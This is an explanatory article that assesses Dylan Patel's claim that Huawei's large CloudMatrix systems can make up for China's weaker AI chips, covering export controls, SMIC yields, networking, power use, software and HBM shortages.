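# Dylan Patel's case that Huawei's large systems can offset China's weaker AI chips

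## What Patel argues and which claim it answers

Dylan Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers. Since 2023 he has argued that US export controls on China rest on too narrow a view of AI hardware. He says that how well a large AI model runs depends on the whole system of chips, networking, cooling and software. In his view, a company with weaker chips can narrow the gap by connecting more of them, if it can build the network and pay for the electricity. Patel thinks Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company and the country's leading designer of AI chips, can do both.

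SemiAnalysis began in 2020 as a solo venture, according to the firm's biography page, *Dylan Patel*. It now sells research, industry models and consulting to AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. One of its products forecasts each customer's demand for AI chips and memory. Many of the numbers in Patel's argument come from models of this kind, which outsiders can check only in part. The firm also advertises these models in its articles. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article on chip smuggling, refers readers several times to the paid version of the data.

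### What an AI chip is, and why China's stay near 7 nm

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished device that goes into a server, as a short guide from the research institute Epoch AI points out. The finished device is a package that holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's data and feed it to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies in one package. A million logic dies are therefore enough for at most half a million of these chips, and none of them can be finished without HBM.

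A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are labeled in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means a newer node that fits more transistors into the same area, so the same amount of silicon does more work. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's chips on nodes much newer than 7 nm. Huawei's partner SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm-class AI chips. Nvidia's last chip of that class was the A100, released in 2020.

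The obstacle is lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The densest chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. The think tank CSIS writes in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* that ASML was about to ship EUV machines to China when the first Trump administration reportedly reached an informal agreement with the Dutch government, in early 2020, to stop it. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can reach 7 nm if the factory prints a layer in several passes, and TSMC mass-produced 7 nm chips by 2018 without EUV. Each further shrink takes more passes, and each pass adds time and chances for error.

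That makes 7 nm a limit SMIC can exceed, but with difficulty. SMIC has since introduced a newer process, N+3, for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. In a 2026 teardown of that chip, SemiAnalysis found that SMIC can keep advancing with DUV lithography, at rising cost and risk. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put SMIC about five years behind TSMC.

The United States restricts finished chips as well as tools. In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2022 it banned exporting AI chips at or above the A100's level to China, along with much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also restricts remote access to advanced chips in third countries and tightens the controls on advanced chip design and fabrication, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting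 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Three meanings of "competitive"

Patel opposes the claim that China cannot make competitive AI chips. The people who state this claim most bluntly tend to be those attacking it. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Jensen Huang told investors that US policy assumes China cannot make AI chips, and called the assumption "clearly wrong". Huang had a financial interest in the matter. On the same call, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge because new controls had stopped sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

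Defenders of the controls usually claim something narrower. Commerce Department under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but he also warned against a false sense of security (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest case in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). He argues that Huawei is falling further behind because the controls limit both the quality and the number of its chips.

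Much of the quarrel comes from the word "competitive", which can apply to three different things.

A chip is competitive if a single package matches a rival's, and by this measure Huawei is clearly behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) concede in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei is a generation behind in chips.

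A system here is a group of chips on one very fast network, and it is competitive if it matches another such group. Engineers call the group a scale-up domain because its chips can work almost as one. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is more powerful on paper, with 384 Ascend 910C chips joined across 16 racks. Patel is comparing these systems when he says Huawei can beat Nvidia.

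Total computing power is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are also weaker, that leaves it with about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. McGuire had earlier reached the same figure for 2026, using assumptions chosen to be generous to Huawei. China has more computing power than it can make, since its companies also use foreign chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Those chips matter a great deal for Chinese AI, but they are not evidence about Huawei.

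A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and policy can depend on which one officials look at. When the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, Bloomberg reported that White House officials had studied CloudMatrix 384 and judged it as good as the NVL72. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the comparison left out the decisive factor, aggregate computing power. Both statements can be true, because the officials were comparing individual systems while Moolenaar was referring to total computing power.

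### The phone chip of 2023

Patel's argument started with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei launched on 29 August 2023, during a visit to China by the US Commerce Secretary. SMIC made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on its 7 nm process, N+2. US rules had aimed to keep SMIC from getting that far. An earlier SMIC process had produced chips for Bitcoin mining, which are simpler. A phone processor is much harder to manufacture because it combines a modem, general-purpose and graphics processors, and circuits for images and AI.

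Two weeks later, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, argued that the export controls were failing. Much of the article is about yield, the share of dies that work. Some commentators had put SMIC's yield at 10 percent, which Patel and his co-authors thought was nonsense for three reasons. Contacts in China had told them that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, roughly double TSMC's rate on comparable or newer nodes, though they called this hearsay. Microscope images by the analysis firm TechInsights showed straight, clean structures. Phones with the chip also performed similarly in tests posted online, whereas chips from a struggling process usually vary.

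Even if that defect rate was right, it would mean a much lower yield for large AI chips than for phone processors. In the simplest model of yield, the share of dies free of defects is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. With D at 0.14, 87 percent of 1 cm² dies, about the size of a phone processor, would have no defects, compared with 43 percent of 6 cm² dies, which are closer to the size of a large AI chip. Patel knew that large dies come later in the life of a process, and expected SMIC to manage them within about two years.

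The system argument already appears in one sentence of the 2023 article, which predicts that advanced packaging and optical links would keep China competitive even if its factories stayed at 5 or 7 nm. The article also forecasts that Huawei and other Chinese firms would have A100-class chips from SMIC in significant volumes within two years. That forecast looks too optimistic, because Patel's firm reported in April 2025 that every Ascend 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained dies from TSMC.

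Patel took the case to ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter hosted by Jordan Schneider, together with Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge at the time. In the episode, *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, O'Laughlin said that most tools for older chips also work for newer ones. Patel complained that the controls covered too little. In the best-known image, he turned Schneider's remark about Jenga pieces into a jigsaw puzzle: if you take away one piece, China can make a replacement, but if you take away a hundred out of two hundred, the job becomes impossible.

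CSIS drew a more cautious conclusion from the same phone, which was that the controls had not achieved everything their designers wanted but had not been shown to be useless. SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, well before the rules of October 2022, so the Kirin 9000S was a poor test of those rules. CSIS's industry contacts also said that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs, which fits Patel's jigsaw rather well.

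### The argument of 2025

The full argument dates from April 2025, when SemiAnalysis published its report on CloudMatrix 384. Patel was the lead author, and O'Laughlin was one of seven co-authors. The two then returned to ChinaTalk for *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, where O'Laughlin spoke mainly about how many parts of the supply chain Huawei is involved in and about rising Chinese orders for chipmaking tools. The steps below are Patel's, though he did not number them.

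1. Systems matter more than single chips. Large models run on many chips at once, and a chip that is waiting for data from another chip does no useful work. Patel ranks networking and system design almost level with the chip itself among Nvidia's strengths. More chips on a good network can then outweigh a weaker chip.
2. Huawei is strong in networking and software. It built its own switches, its own equivalent of NVLink (Nvidia's fast network between chips) and its own optical transceivers, the parts that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel rates its AI software above that of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips.
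3. China can afford the extra power. Huawei's system draws about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's, but China has added the equivalent of the entire US grid since 2011.
4. SMIC can make enough dies even at poor yields. Patel's example was a "paltry" 20 percent, at which he thought SMIC could still turn out millions of Ascend chips, because foreign suppliers kept selling it tools.
5. Controls aimed at single chips therefore miss their target. Patel told ChinaTalk that Washington should have dealt with chipmaking equipment before it banned Nvidia's H20.

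Patel's case doesn't require Huawei's chip to equal Nvidia's. If his claims about systems, networking and power hold, Huawei can build a competitive system. Competitive total computing power depends on his claim about SMIC, for which his own evidence is weakest. In the heading of their section on electricity, Patel and colleagues write that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They also report that most Ascend 910C chips contained dies from TSMC and that Huawei's memory came largely from Samsung. CloudMatrix 384 is therefore good evidence of Huawei's ability to design and connect chips, but much weaker evidence that China can manufacture the parts.

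The other premises have fared better. Hardly anyone disputes the premise about power, and McGuire lists electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. Patel's view of Huawei's software has grown more favorable. The 2023 article called software a challenge. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, October 2026) describes Huawei's software ecosystem as mature, but adds that Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own and relies on DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer, to prove that its chips can train and run a leading lab's models. Being "better than AMD's" is also a modest standard for Huawei's software, because the rival is Nvidia.

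SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in September 2025 that SMIC's supply of logic dies would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. If that was right, the question is now whether there is enough memory to go with those dies.

Patel told ChinaTalk that banning the H20 was perhaps necessary, and his main objection was that the government had left chipmaking tools for last, so his conclusion about controls is not a case against having them. His premises also support controls. Using five weak chips in place of one strong one takes far more silicon and memory for the same result, so limiting how many chips China can make hurts this strategy more than limiting how good each chip can be.

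## How 384 weaker chips can match 72 stronger ones, and what it costs in power

CloudMatrix 384 has 16 racks. Twelve hold the processors, 32 to a rack, and four hold only network switches. A quarter of the racks go to switches because 384 weak chips can match 72 strong ones only if each chip can exchange data quickly with all the others.

### The network

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public description of the system, which has 48 servers with eight AI chips each. Most of the research team works at Huawei and the rest at SiliconFlow, an AI infrastructure company.

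Every server contains seven switches. Each has 16 links, each to a different switch in the network racks, and each of those switches has 48 ports, one for every server. Any two servers are therefore the same distance apart on the network. A server's outgoing links together have the same capacity as its internal ones, so all 384 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, which makes the network "non-blocking". Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

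At these speeds copper cable works only over short distances, which is one reason Nvidia keeps all 72 chips of its system in one rack. Huawei uses optical links to cover longer distances. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers in its system, or 18 per AI chip, and each transceiver can carry 400 gigabits per second. They say the system has no copper links, while Epoch AI describes copper inside the racks and fiber between them.

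In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system called Ranger, with 256 H100 chips, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the optical transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. CloudMatrix also uses optical transceivers and two layers of switches. Huawei saves some money and power with a transceiver that leaves out the most expensive chip, though Patel told ChinaTalk that this type is somewhat less reliable. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel said that transceivers in general fail more often than AI chips do. Nvidia could drop Ranger because its chips were strong enough to work well in smaller groups, an option Huawei didn't have.

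### The arithmetic

The comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a simple multiplication. Huawei's system has 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, or 5.3 times as many. An Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's rack performs 2,500 trillion, so the Ascend has 0.31 of its performance. Multiplying 5.3 by 0.31 gives Huawei's system about 1.7 times the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces the specifications that SemiAnalysis compiled:

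| | One Blackwell chip | One Ascend 910C | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei's system relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (dense BF16) | 2.5 PFLOPS | 0.78 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7 times |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 128 GB | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 times |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.0 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Scale-up network bandwidth | 7.2 Tb/s | 2.8 Tb/s | 518 Tb/s | 1,075 Tb/s | 2.1 times |

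Huawei's lead is larger in memory than in arithmetic. That helps when a model generates text, because the chips have to reread the model's weights repeatedly and often wait for memory. Huawei's system also has more network bandwidth relative to its computing speed. Each Ascend has about 3.6 gigabits per second of scale-up bandwidth for every trillion operations per second it can perform, compared with 2.9 for each Blackwell chip.

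However, comparing the systems in BF16 favors Huawei. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which makes them much faster on work that tolerates the lower precision. The smallest format that Zuo and colleagues list for the 910C is 8-bit. In the 2026 interview, Patel himself objected to comparing Nvidia's older and newer chips on 16-bit performance, because Nvidia has optimized its recent generations for smaller formats.

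Patel has made this comparison less precisely in speech than in writing. He told ChinaTalk that Huawei's system had two to three times the performance "in memory and FLOPS", which is about right for memory but too high for arithmetic. He also said Huawei would use "2-3x the power to achieve 2-3x the performance", but his firm's figures show the system using about four times the power for 1.7 times the arithmetic performance.

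### The electricity

CloudMatrix needs about 2.5 times as much energy as the NVL72 for the same calculation, going by the current text of the SemiAnalysis report, and draws 4.1 times as much power overall. Published versions of the report differ slightly. The current subtitle has 2.6 times the energy per operation, while Tom's Hardware gives power draws of 559 and 145 kilowatts, which works out at 2.3 times the energy per operation. On the podcast, Patel put the power draw at 550 kilowatts for CloudMatrix and 140 for the NVL72.

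Huawei's system draws 550 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts for each of its 384 chips, including each chip's share of the switches and other equipment. Nvidia's system draws 1.9 kilowatts per chip on the same basis. An Ascend chip uses less power than a Blackwell chip but does far less computation.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts, together they would need about 1.1 gigawatts. Patel adds 20 to 30 percent for cooling and conversion losses, which would bring the total to around 1.4 gigawatts.

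China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9 percent more than a year earlier, according to official figures in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Capacity grew by roughly 400 gigawatts over that year, or 1.1 gigawatts a day. A year's production of Ascend chips needs about as much capacity as China adds in a day.

China's generating capacity overstates what its power plants deliver, especially since nearly half of it is solar and wind. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power on average from January to October, or about a third of the time. Average output was therefore roughly 1,400 gigawatts, and the Ascend chips would use 0.1 percent of that. The average number of full-power hours was 214 lower than a year earlier, so generation is growing more slowly than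 capacity.

Patel's premise about power would hold even if Huawei made far more chips than it can. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei would need about 29 million Ascend 910Cs to match that, and they would draw about 42 gigawatts, a tenth of the generating capacity China adds in a year.

The electricity bill is also modest compared with the price of the chips. Tom's Hardware cites a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, a CloudMatrix running all year would use about $270,000 worth of electricity, some $200,000 more than an NVL72. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for one of Huawei's newer chips, the Ascend 950DT, and 384 chips at that price would cost about $7.7 million.

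The idea that power gives China an advantage over the United States has weakened since 2025. In March 2026 Patel said that power would not be the main bottleneck in the United States either. He expected American companies to get hundreds of gigawatts from gas turbines, ship engines, fuel cells and other sources outside the grid. Batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free up another 20 percent of the US grid's capacity of about 1,000 gigawatts. He conceded that regulation would be difficult and electricians were scarce.

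Many of these power sources are expensive, but Patel thinks the expense will hardly matter to buyers. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, because the chip costs so much more than its electricity. This is also why Huawei can afford an inefficient system. Abundant electricity makes China's weak chips usable, but it gives China little advantage over a rival that has enough power and better chips.

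### What chips lose by working together

The multiplication above assumes that the performance of separate chips can be added together. In March 2026, Patel explained why it can't when his interviewer asked whether the industry could get around a shortage of the newest chips by going back to 7 nm. Huawei is in much the same position, though not by choice.

His answer was mostly about how fast data moves. Inside a chip, it moves at tens to hundreds of terabytes per second. Between chips in the same rack, it moves at about one terabyte per second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A large model's data has to cross these boundaries constantly. DeepSeek was already spreading its model over 160 chips more than a year before the interview. Each crossing takes time and energy, and a more powerful chip needs fewer of them.

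The effect can be much larger than specifications suggest. Patel compared Nvidia's Blackwell chips with the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. On paper, the difference is two- or threefold. But he put Blackwell's advantage at about 20 times when the chips serve DeepSeek's model or Kimi K2.5, another large Chinese model, at 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. He noted that both generations use the same process node, so smaller transistors can't explain the gap. He attributed it to the combined effect of computing power per chip, networking and memory bandwidth.

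This strongly supports Patel's claim that systems matter, but it casts doubt on the claim that many weak chips can match fewer strong ones. If specifications can understate Nvidia's progress by this much, multiplying 5.3 by 0.31 may be a poor way to estimate performance on the same kind of work. If an Ascend 910C did as well as a Hopper chip at 100 tokens per second, and Blackwell's 20-fold advantage held for each chip, CloudMatrix would deliver about a quarter of the NVL72's output instead of 1.7 times as much.

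That is probably too harsh on Huawei. The Hopper chips DeepSeek used sat in servers of eight, and traffic between servers had to use a slower network. CloudMatrix connects 384 chips without that slower network. Each can exchange data with chips in other racks at 0.35 to 0.4 terabytes per second, three or four times the speed Patel gave for traffic between racks, but less than half of what a chip gets inside an NVL72. Only testing both systems on the same work would show how much of the gap this closes.

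### Systems with thousands of chips

Huawei is now making the scale-up domain much larger with its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which can connect up to 8,192 of the newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of that size, so not every chip can have full bandwidth to every other at once. The network has levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighboring chips have fast, direct connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, where congestion may delay it.

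Huawei advertises that each chip can send 1 terabyte of data per second into the network, but the data may reach distant chips more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the measurements outsiders would need to judge this, such as the bandwidth between pairs of chips.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which suit such a network better than other models do. They contain many sub-networks (the "experts") but send each token to only a few of them. With more chips, each chip has fewer experts to store and run, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks this could partly make up for the weakness of each chip if the software keeps most of the traffic local.

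The version Huawei showed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article on the Chinese trade site IT168. A system of that size is a single pod, so it doesn't need the top level of the network, where congestion is the biggest concern.

Larger systems also use more power to move data. In September 2026 Huawei presented a 4,096-chip system for its upcoming Ascend 960, in which 5,500 new optical units replace 40,000 conventional transceivers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's estimate that this saves more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses.

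### Results from serving models

Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C systems were in place, according to TechNode. The most detailed evidence on how well these systems run a trained model is still a test by Zuo and colleagues, who ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of a system's 384 chips. They used 96 chips to read users' prompts and 160 to write the answers.

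When reading prompts, each Ascend 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second, against 6,288 for an H100 in a published test. When writing, it produced 1,943 tokens per second, against the H100's 2,172. The Ascend was therefore about 90 percent as fast as an H100, although its peak 8-bit performance is only about three quarters as high. Using an 8-bit version of the model barely changed its accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

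Part of this performance seems to come from the network. Engineers often alternate between two batches of requests, so that the chips can calculate for one while data for the other is on its way. On H100 clusters this reportedly raised writing speed by 35 percent. On CloudMatrix it added less than 10 percent because, according to Zuo and colleagues, the chips were already spending less time waiting for data.

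Huawei and its partner ran this test themselves but took the Nvidia results from other publications, which used somewhat different settings. The paper's headline figure for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes the work is perfectly balanced. More importantly, the paper compares Huawei's system with Hopper chips, so it does not test Patel's claim about the NVL72.

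Huawei's throughput also dropped steeply when users wanted faster answers. Each chip produced a total of 1,943 tokens per second when each user received about 20 per second, but only 538 when each user received about 67. Patel put Blackwell 20 times ahead of Hopper at a still faster speed of 100 tokens per second per user.

### Software and training

Training depends even more on software. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, is CANN. Zuo and colleagues described moving existing programs to CANN as "almost friction-free". But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

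Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, a less favorable view than Patel's. But it thinks Huawei could catch up, because Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have good reason to find CANN's faults and help fix them. Huawei has made that easier by publishing CANN's source code. It has also released the training code for its own model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

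*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a project at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives an idea of how much better software can improve the performance of the same chips. It describes the post-training (further training of an existing model) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on CloudMatrix hardware. With openly available training settings, the chips reached only 11.67 percent of their theoretical performance, and communication took up 52.2 percent of the working time. The team then raised utilization to 34.22 percent by changing how it divided the model among the chips, overlapping more of the communication with calculation and rewriting slow parts of the code.

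Much of the lost time was therefore avoidable. Traffic between experts, which the CloudMatrix network handles well, had taken only 7.6 percent of the total, far less than traffic from other ways of splitting up the model.

Before the software improvements, an NVL72 would have matched CloudMatrix by using 19 percent of its theoretical performance, compared with 57 percent afterwards. This almost threefold difference is larger than Huawei's 1.7-fold hardware lead on paper.

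Pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch, is a tougher test because it uses more chips for longer. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in running models but struggling with training. That month, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that more Chinese labs were experimenting with domestic chips for the earlier stages of training.

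By November there was a much larger example. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from China Telecom, describes pretraining a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, about as many as in 21 CloudMatrix systems. DeepSeek's failure with R2 is therefore no longer a good reason to think that Ascend chips can't handle a large training run.

China Telecom's engineers had to design the model around the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying matrices, but weaker at other calculations and short of memory bandwidth, so the engineers gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This increased training speed by about 10 percent. The model's quality remains unclear because China Telecom released a preview without benchmark scores, as Faisal (2026) points out in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*.

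DeepSeek may soon try again with its next model, V5, which it reportedly plans to train on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). A leading lab's success with a flagship model would be better evidence for Huawei than anything so far.

Even developers that work closely with Huawei remain short of computing power. At an event held by the Chinese AI company MiniMax in December 2026, a Huawei engineer explained how Ascend chips run MiniMax's models through a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. At the same event, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan explained the score by saying limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building the model.

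## How many chips China can make

Patel claims that SMIC could make "millions" of Ascend chips even if only 20 percent of its dies worked, which can be roughly checked from the size of the die. Each Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 80 of these dies, after allowing for space lost at the round edge. At a yield of 20 percent, 16 of the 80 would work, enough for eight chips.

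SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm and newer lines by the end of the year, and that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of them. Some chips fail during packaging. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an autumn 2025 interview, Chris McGuire assumed that 75 percent survive and called his assumptions generous.

| Wafers per month | Working dies per month at 20% yield | Ascend 910Cs per year | Ascend 910Cs per year if a quarter fail in packaging |
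|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 320,000 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 45,000 | 720,000 | 4.3 million | 3.2 million |

Patel's arithmetic therefore works, but making two million chips a year would take a large share of SMIC's capacity. It would need about 21,000 wafers a month, or 28,000 (62 percent of the total) with packaging losses included.

SMIC could probably spare that many. McGuire says China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year on the same lines. Epoch AI says one recent Huawei phone chip has an area of 137 mm², so about 460 fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of them work, 50 million phone chips need about 13,000 wafers a month, leaving 32,000. Other Chinese AI chip designers, such as Cambricon, would get very little, at least until SMIC expands. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

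The SemiAnalysis article also states that 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which is impossible because that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, even if every one works. The firm presumably meant millions per year, which is how The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports the figure. At 20 percent yield, SMIC would get 3.8 million working dies a year.

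### SMIC's yield

Outsiders can still only guess at SMIC's yield on large dies. SemiAnalysis called it poor in 2025 without publishing a number. McGuire thought 30 percent was a generous estimate and 10 percent was low but possible.

The newest evidence is indirect. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, much smaller than those in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because Huawei could use TSMC's dies for many of its 910Cs but depends much more on SMIC for the 950.

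The simple yield formula, e^(−D×A), where D is defect density and A is die area, gives an estimate of how much this helps. A 20 percent yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.24 defects per square centimeter, well above the 0.14 that Patel had heard about in 2023. At the same defect rate, 38 percent of 400 mm² dies would work. About 140 of these fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get enough working dies for 27 Ascend 950s per wafer, instead of eight 910Cs. Each 950 has roughly two-thirds of the 910C's computing power on paper, so a wafer of 950s would provide about twice as much in total. The real gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which could have more defects.

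Epoch AI also gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips are usable. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of 910C dies would be usable, close to Patel's "paltry" 20 percent. But the 70 percent is an assumption, so the example shows only that a yield like Patel's is compatible with a healthy phone business.

### The stock of foreign parts

Huawei's early production is weak evidence of how many chips SMIC can make, because Huawei had a large stock of dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. They put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two.

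Huawei stockpiled memory too. By SemiAnalysis' count, China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced restrictions, and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Making these chips would take at most 2.2 million working dies. Even if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough.

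The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 chip production at 200,000, a quarter of SemiAnalysis' estimate. McGuire found the department's figure credible, partly because Bloomberg had reported that Huawei would double production to 600,000 in 2026, which implied about 300,000 in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025.

SemiAnalysis explicitly includes chips with TSMC dies in its figure. If the Commerce Department counted only the chips Huawei could make with SMIC dies, both figures could be roughly right. The higher figure seems more likely for total production, since Huawei had enough foreign dies and memory to reach it. McGuire acknowledged that nobody knew how many of the dies came from SMIC. He pointed out that a larger share from TSMC would mean that enforcement had failed more badly, but also that SMIC was weaker.

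### Memory becomes the limit

In September 2025, five months after telling ChinaTalk that Huawei could make millions of chips, Patel was the lead author of a SemiAnalysis article with a much lower forecast. SemiAnalysis no longer considered logic dies the main problem and expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. It estimated that CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers and phones), could make only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. It thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

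Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, five or six times as many as the forecast allowed. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion method to each type of chip:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
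| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

SemiAnalysis's forecast of the number of chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also assumes that each chip uses four larger stacks instead of eight, so its 240,000 chips contain fewer than a million stacks, half the number SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT to make. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), a more independent source, also found that technical barriers were delaying CXMT's mass production.

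Huawei's foreign memory lasted longer than SemiAnalysis predicted. According to Epoch AI, Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled HBM for about 280,000 more 910Cs, and smuggled memory had saved it another 150,000 chips' worth.

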